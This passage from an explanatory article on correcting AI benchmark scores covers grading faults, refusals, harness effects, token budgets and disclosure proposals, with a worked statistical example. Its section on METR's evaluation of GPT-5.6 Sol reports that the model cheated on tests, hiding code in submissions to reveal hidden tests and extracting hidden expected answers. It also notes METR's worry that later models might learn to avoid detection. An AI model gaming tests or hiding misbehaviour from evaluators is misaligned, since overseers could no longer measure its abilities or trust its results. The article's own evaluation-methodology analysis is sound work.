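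Suppose only half of a model's conversations are graded, and it succeeds in 60% of those. Its recorded score is 30%, but its true score could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Doubling the score to 60% would be right only if the ungraded conversations went as well as the graded ones. That is doubtful, because a model that ends a conversation in an unusual way may have done other things differently too. If the records show the final state of each booking, an evaluator can use them to grade the missing half.

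The fault could also affect studies that use the leaderboard's data, such as *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. If that paper's data include the ungraded conversations, and some models ended conversations improperly more often than others, part of the apparent interaction between model and harness is due to the grading fault.

### Refusals

A model that refuses a task gets the same mark as one that can't do it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Fable could score well below Mythos on a test of either subject without being less capable.

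Suppose Fable refuses 40 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 42 of the other 60. Counting the refusals as failures gives 42%, and dropping them gives 70%. If it could have solved all 40 refused tasks, the score would be 82%. Dropping them assumes that the refused tasks are as easy as the others, but safeguards are most likely to block the more dangerous tasks, which may also be harder. If Mythos solved the same 42 tasks and 16 of the 40 that Fable refused, the model's score without safeguards would be 58%.

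If Anthropic grants access to Mythos, the evaluator can test it directly and doesn't need a formula. Mythos's score is then useful for judging the model's ability, and Fable's for judging what the public can do with it. Without access, the evaluator can report only the range from 42% to 82%.

The calculation is more complicated if a weaker model answers the blocked prompts, as happened with earlier versions of Fable, because the score then partly reflects the substitute's work. Vals AI scored Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench with and without the tasks a substitute helped complete, but neither score is what the model would have got if it had answered everything itself.

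### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) had the same problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness.

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon with three different treatments of such runs:

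| Runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that, under this rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would multiply Sol's estimate by at least 24. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks.

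The interval for the middle estimate extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. It is so wide because dropping the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The estimate for long tasks then depends mainly on extrapolating the curve fitted to shorter ones.

### Why no statistical model can choose between the three

Suppose a model attempts a group of long tasks 20 times. It succeeds honestly in 4 runs, fails honestly in 6 and cheats in 10. Its success rate if it had kept to the rules every time would be

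success rate = honest successes + cheating × q

where the first two terms are shares of all the runs, here 20% and 50%. q is the share of the cheating runs that would have succeeded without cheating. Each of METR's treatments gives q a different value:

| Runs with cheating | Value of q | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 0 | 20% |
| Dropped | 4/10 = 0.4 | 40% |
| Count as successes | 1 | 70% |

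In the first two rows, these tasks are longer than the model's 50% time horizon, and in the last row they are shorter. The data can't determine which is correct, because none of the ten runs shows what would have happened without cheating. A thousand more runs would make the 20% and 50% estimates more precise, but q would still be unknown.

A model that cheats mainly when it is stuck has a low q, and one that cheats because cheating is quicker may have a high one. If an analyst assumed a range of values for q and fitted a regression, the resulting estimate and its interval would depend on that assumption. Comparing how well the curves fit under the three treatments wouldn't help either, because each treatment changes the data being fitted.

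The choice also depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. A customer who would reject any work that broke the rules should count cheating as failure, regardless of what the model could have done honestly. Someone who wants to know how often a model can get its work past an automatic grader should count successful cheating as success. Only a researcher who wants to know what the model could do within the rules needs q.

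New tests could provide some evidence about q. An evaluator could close the loopholes and rerun the same tasks, or state the rules more clearly, since METR believes the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Other models would have to take the revised test too before anyone could compare them with Sol. Sol might also find loopholes the evaluator had missed.

### What such results still show about the system

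METR still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which came from OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response. The conclusion is plausible but less independent than a successful measurement would have been.

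The 11.3-hour figure is also useful as a cautious estimate. Sol got no credit for runs in which it cheated, so its ability within the rules should be at least that high, apart from sampling error and any cheating that METR missed. The estimate is enough to judge whether Sol can do a two-hour task, but not whether it is better than Opus 4.6.

Sol's cheating is also a result, because a company that gives Sol a long task should expect to spend time checking how it did the work, and a success rate doesn't include that time. METR found the openness of Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

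Berman's 96.2% is more like Kipchoge's run in Vienna. It shows that Opus 5 with a computer can win nearly all the public games for about $22 each, whatever it would have scored without one. His results for Opus 5 and Sol are fairly comparable as systems, since both had a computer and played the same games, each in its maker's coding harness. With only 25 games, though, some of the 22-point lead could be luck.

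ARC Prize lists runs like Berman's separately, on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which accepts harnesses with code tools. The leaderboard's ARC-AGI-3 scores are self-reported results on the public games. They range from 5.2%, for a version of OpenClaw with memory and code tools, to 100%, so access to code tools doesn't guarantee a high score. The model's name is missing from most entries, so the leaderboard shows what some systems can do but is little help in ranking the models inside them.

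## A full adjustment, worked from raw scores to a stated uncertainty

Suppose a developer announces that its model, A, scores 72% on a benchmark of 200 tasks, and a public leaderboard lists a rival, B, at 58% on the same tasks. All figures for A, B and the anchor models in this example are made up. The two models ran under different conditions:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harness | Its maker's | Shared |
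| Token budget | 10 million | 1 million |
| Graded attempts per task | 3, and any success counts | 1 |
| Score | 72% | 58% |

We compare how the models would perform under B's conditions. We convert A's score rather than B's because A's records cover more attempts and longer runs.

### Correcting A's score

A made three attempts at each of the 200 tasks. It solved 108 tasks three times, 18 twice and 18 once. The published 72% is the share of tasks it solved at least once (144 of 200). A succeeded in 378 of its 600 attempts, so its single-attempt score is 63%.

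In 330 of those 378 successes, A reached the answer within its first million tokens. Its score at B's budget is therefore 330/600 = 55%, which is 3 points below B's. Neither correction so far has used data from any other model.

The harness correction does need data from other models. Four anchor models ran the 200 tasks in both harnesses, with one attempt and one million tokens. Switching to A's harness changed their log-odds of success by −0.08, 0.21, 0.39 and 0.68, an average gain of 0.30. A's 55% is ln(55/45) = 0.20 in log-odds. Subtracting 0.30 gives −0.10, or an estimated score of about 47.5% in the other harness.

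| A's score after each correction | Score | A's lead in points | A's lead in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 72% | 14 | 0.62 |
| One attempt | 63% | 5 | 0.21 |
| One million tokens | 55% | −3 | −0.12 |
| Shared harness | 47.5% | −10.5 | −0.42 |

The three corrections are of similar size in points, but the harness correction is much less certain than the other two.

### Adding up the uncertainty

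The anchors' gains have a standard deviation of 0.32, and some of that is luck. With 200 tasks, each gain has a standard error of about 0.20, so the true spread between models is about √(0.32² − 0.20²) = 0.25.

That spread enters the calculation twice. The average of four anchors could differ from the average for all models, with a standard error of 0.25/√4 = 0.125. A's own gain could also differ from the average for all models, typically by 0.25. Independent errors combine by adding their variances:

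| Source of error | Standard error | Variance | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling error in A's score | 0.142 | 0.020 | 17% |
| Sampling error in B's score | 0.143 | 0.021 | 17% |
| Average of the four anchors | 0.125 | 0.016 | 13% |
| A's departure from the average gain | 0.250 | 0.063 | 53% |
| Total | 0.345 | 0.119 | 100% |

B leads by 0.42 with a standard error of about 0.35, so the 95% interval for its lead runs from −0.25 to 1.10. A's 14-point lead has gone, but the data don't establish that B is better. In percentages, A would score somewhere between 33% and 63% in the shared harness. (The sampling errors are slightly cautious, because A had three attempts per task and both models took the same tasks.)

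The 0.25 for A's own departure belongs in the uncertainty, even though the check for a constant shift doesn't quite reject one at the usual 5% threshold. The check gives Q = 7.6 for these anchors, where a constant shift would give 3 on average and a value at least as high as 7.6 about one time in eighteen. Without the 0.25, the interval narrows to between −0.04 and 0.89, and B looks almost certain to be ahead. That interval is too narrow because it assumes that A gains exactly as much from its harness as the average model does, when the four anchors' gains ranged from slightly below zero to 0.68.

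### Why four anchors make even the wider interval too narrow

The interval from −0.25 to 1.10 treats the spread of 0.25 as known, but four models are too few to estimate it accurately. Even if every gain were free of sampling error, an observed spread of 0.25 among four models would be compatible with a true spread from 0.14 to 0.93. Statisticians allow for this by replacing the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one from the t distribution, which is about 2.3 here.

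The standard error of 0.125 for the anchors' average also leaves out random variation in the anchors' own runs. Including it raises the standard error to 0.16. With both changes, the interval for B's lead runs from about −0.40 to 1.25.

No formula can correct for a poor choice of anchors. A's maker built the harness for A, so if the anchors all come from other companies, their gains may be of little use for estimating A's.

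### Changing the assumptions

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation under different assumptions to see which ones could change the conclusion. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the simpler method behind the first interval:

| Changed assumption | B's lead | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.42 | −0.25 to 1.10 |
| A scores 4 points more if told of the smaller token budget | 0.26 | −0.42 to 0.94 |
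| A's prompt was a lucky choice that added 2 points | 0.50 | −0.17 to 1.18 |
| Gains vary twice as much between models | 0.42 | −0.74 to 1.59 |
| A's expected gain from its harness is 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.00 to 1.35 |

If A benefits more from this harness than the anchors did because its maker trained it there, A's estimate should go down rather than up, as in the last row. A's 55% already includes that benefit, so the more the harness contributed, the less A would score without it.

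So no special benefit, however large, can restore A's lead in the shared harness. A would draw level with B only if 0.20 − gain = 0.32, a gain of −0.12. That means A would do worse in its maker's harness than in the shared one, with a gain 0.42 below the anchors' average. If gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, about one model in twenty would fall that far below. It can happen, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6 on CORE-Bench v1.1.

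The special benefit counts in A's favour if the evaluator is comparing deployed systems. If customers use A in its maker's harness and B in the shared one, the evaluator should skip the harness correction. At one attempt and one million tokens, A then scores 55% and B scores 58%. B leads by 0.12 in log-odds, but the interval runs from −0.27 to 0.52, so the evaluator can't tell which system is better.

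### Which extra run would help most

Testing A in the shared harness would remove the need for anchors altogether. It would also settle how A behaves when it knows it has only a million tokens. The table compares this with two other ways to spend money, assuming that the estimate of B's lead stays at 0.42:

| Extra runs | Extra attempts | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.345 | −0.25 to 1.10 |
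| Four more anchors in both harnesses | 1,600 | 0.333 | −0.23 to 1.08 |
| 200 new tasks for A and B | 400 | 0.314 | −0.19 to 1.04 |
| A in the shared harness | 200 | 0.201 | 0.03 to 0.82 |

The direct test is the cheapest option and the only one that could establish B's lead. Even with unlimited new tasks, the interval for that lead would run from −0.13 to 0.97, because running A and B on more tasks doesn't measure how much A gains from its harness. The direct test might still be inconclusive. If A scored 50% instead of the predicted 47.5%, the interval would include zero.

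Running B in A's harness would be about as precise, but it would answer a different question, namely which model is better in A's harness.

### What developers would have to publish

The calculation requires records that developers often don't publish. If A's developer had published only the 72%, A's single-attempt score could be anywhere from 24% (if A solved each of the 144 tasks just once) to 72% (if it solved each of them every time). The result of every attempt, listed by task, lets readers calculate a single figure instead of a range.

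Without the token logs, an evaluator would have to use a rate of gain measured on other tests. On five benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found average gains ranging from 0.1 to 11.7 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Those rates would put A's score at one million tokens between 51% and 63%, and B's lead between 0.09 and 0.57 before allowing for chance.

Results by task are also useful when evaluators use different parts of a benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported scores on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 489. With results by task, a reader can rescore both companies' models on the tasks they share, drop faulty tasks, and compare the models task by task.

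Anchor runs are useful only with a record of the harness version. They are also the hardest item to obtain, because someone has to pay for them and A's maker has to let other companies' models run in its harness. Without them, a reader can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the harnesses.

### Proposals for disclosure

The Harness Card proposed by Zhang and colleagues would cover part of this list. It describes a harness under seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Its minimum entries include time and step limits, the policy for compressing old messages, and the rules for retrying a failed action. Two such cards would have shown that A and B ran in different harnesses. They couldn't have supplied the figure of 0.30, because a description of a harness doesn't show how much it helps.

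Zhang and colleagues propose a grid in which at least two models each run in at least two harnesses, with the same tasks, grader and stopping rules. Completing the smallest such grid in this example would take two more runs, A in the shared harness and B in A's harness.

They ran a larger grid themselves, testing three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and running each combination twice. The minimal harness kept the whole history and never retried a failed tool. The fullest harness summarised old steps, checked the model's work at each step and could return to an earlier state after an error.

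| Model | Minimal harness | Full harness | Gain in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 65.5% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 63.5% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 60.5% | 0.35 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that harnesses produced nearly eight times as much variance as models. But they chose models that were almost tied on a coding leaderboard and harnesses that differed by design, so the ratio would be smaller in a more varied group of models. They also report that the models' order reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Some of those reversals depend on gaps of half a point, which are far too small to measure with 100 tasks.

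The last column is more useful for correcting scores. The gains have a spread of only 0.11, less than half the 0.25 assumed for A's harness, so anchors would have worked fairly well here. But three models are too few to rely on, and harnesses that one team designed for an experiment may suit different models more evenly than a company's own product does.

NIST's draft AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, takes a broader approach, covering how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems.

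According to Princeton University's comment, the draft advises evaluators to consider reporting results for individual test items as well as averages, and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the draft's coverage of harnesses, stopping conditions, and budgets in tokens, time and cost. If evaluators reported all of this, readers would have much of what they need to correct A's score for attempts and tokens.

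The draft also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for variation in the prompt format or the test environment. An analysis that leaves out the 0.25 makes this mistake. An evaluator who follows the warning will at least say that the interval is too narrow, but needs anchor runs or a direct test to find out by how much. A mixed model, which NIST recommends in its separate AI 800-3 report, would need the same runs.

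Ten governments and institutions, including the UK, the US and the European Union, built on the draft to produce the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). Evaluators following it should keep full logs and record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all relevant settings. Those records would include nearly everything needed to correct A's score, but evaluators may keep them without publishing them. The document largely leaves problems specific to testing agents, including harness design, to other guidance.

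As a starting point, the document suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to adjust prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. In this example, that split would remove the luck in A's choice of prompt, but it would leave only 40 to 60 of the 200 tasks for scoring, which would roughly double the sampling error. The document describes these percentages as only a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with 200 tasks has good reason to tune on a smaller share.

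### Outside auditors, cost and trade secrets

Another proposal is for independent auditors to run the tests that developers report at a model's launch. A developer would give the auditor access to the model at least a week before release. If the developer wanted a test run in its own harness, the auditor would also run it in a standard harness and publish both scores. This would have supplied the missing run for A.

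The proposal is modelled on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but carmakers take part because good ratings sell cars. AI developers have less reason to volunteer while buyers accept the developers' own figures, so large customers might have to require an audit before signing a contract. NIST already runs an outside testing programme, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. It uses test data that the models haven't seen, but it will focus at first on models that process images as well as text.

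Cost is a serious objection to testing every model twice, but how serious depends on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues' whole grid of 1,800 attempts cost $216, or 12 cents per attempt, while HAL's published study cost about $1.84 per attempt. At those rates, 200 attempts with A in the shared harness would cost between $24 and $370. On ARC-AGI-3, where a single run of GPT-6 Astra cost at least $17,000, testing in a second harness is a large expense for a non-profit organisation, though not for the company that made the model. The international network leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should prioritise. For comparing A and B, the direct test should come before adding more anchors or tasks.

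Developers may also object that their harnesses are trade secrets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies have strong incentives to compete on this software, and a full Harness Card would reveal some of its design. But most of the records used to correct A's score, such as the version number and a table of the task, result and token count for each of 600 attempts, would reveal little about how the harness works. An auditor could run the harness under a confidentiality agreement, although outsiders then couldn't repeat the test.

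The most helpful run would test A in the shared harness. Anyone with ordinary paid access to A can do this without waiting for A's maker to disclose anything.

Full transcripts are harder to release because they may reveal the harness's prompts and can contain solutions that later models might learn in training. For similar reasons, NIST suggests that benchmark developers consider sharing solution data only on request. Transcripts could be shared the same way, while the table of attempts and token counts stays public.

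Even with disclosure rules, the developer may change the model after the auditor tests it and before the public can use it. It is difficult to check from outside that the two versions are the same, but the auditor could repeat a sample of the tasks on the released model and compare the results.
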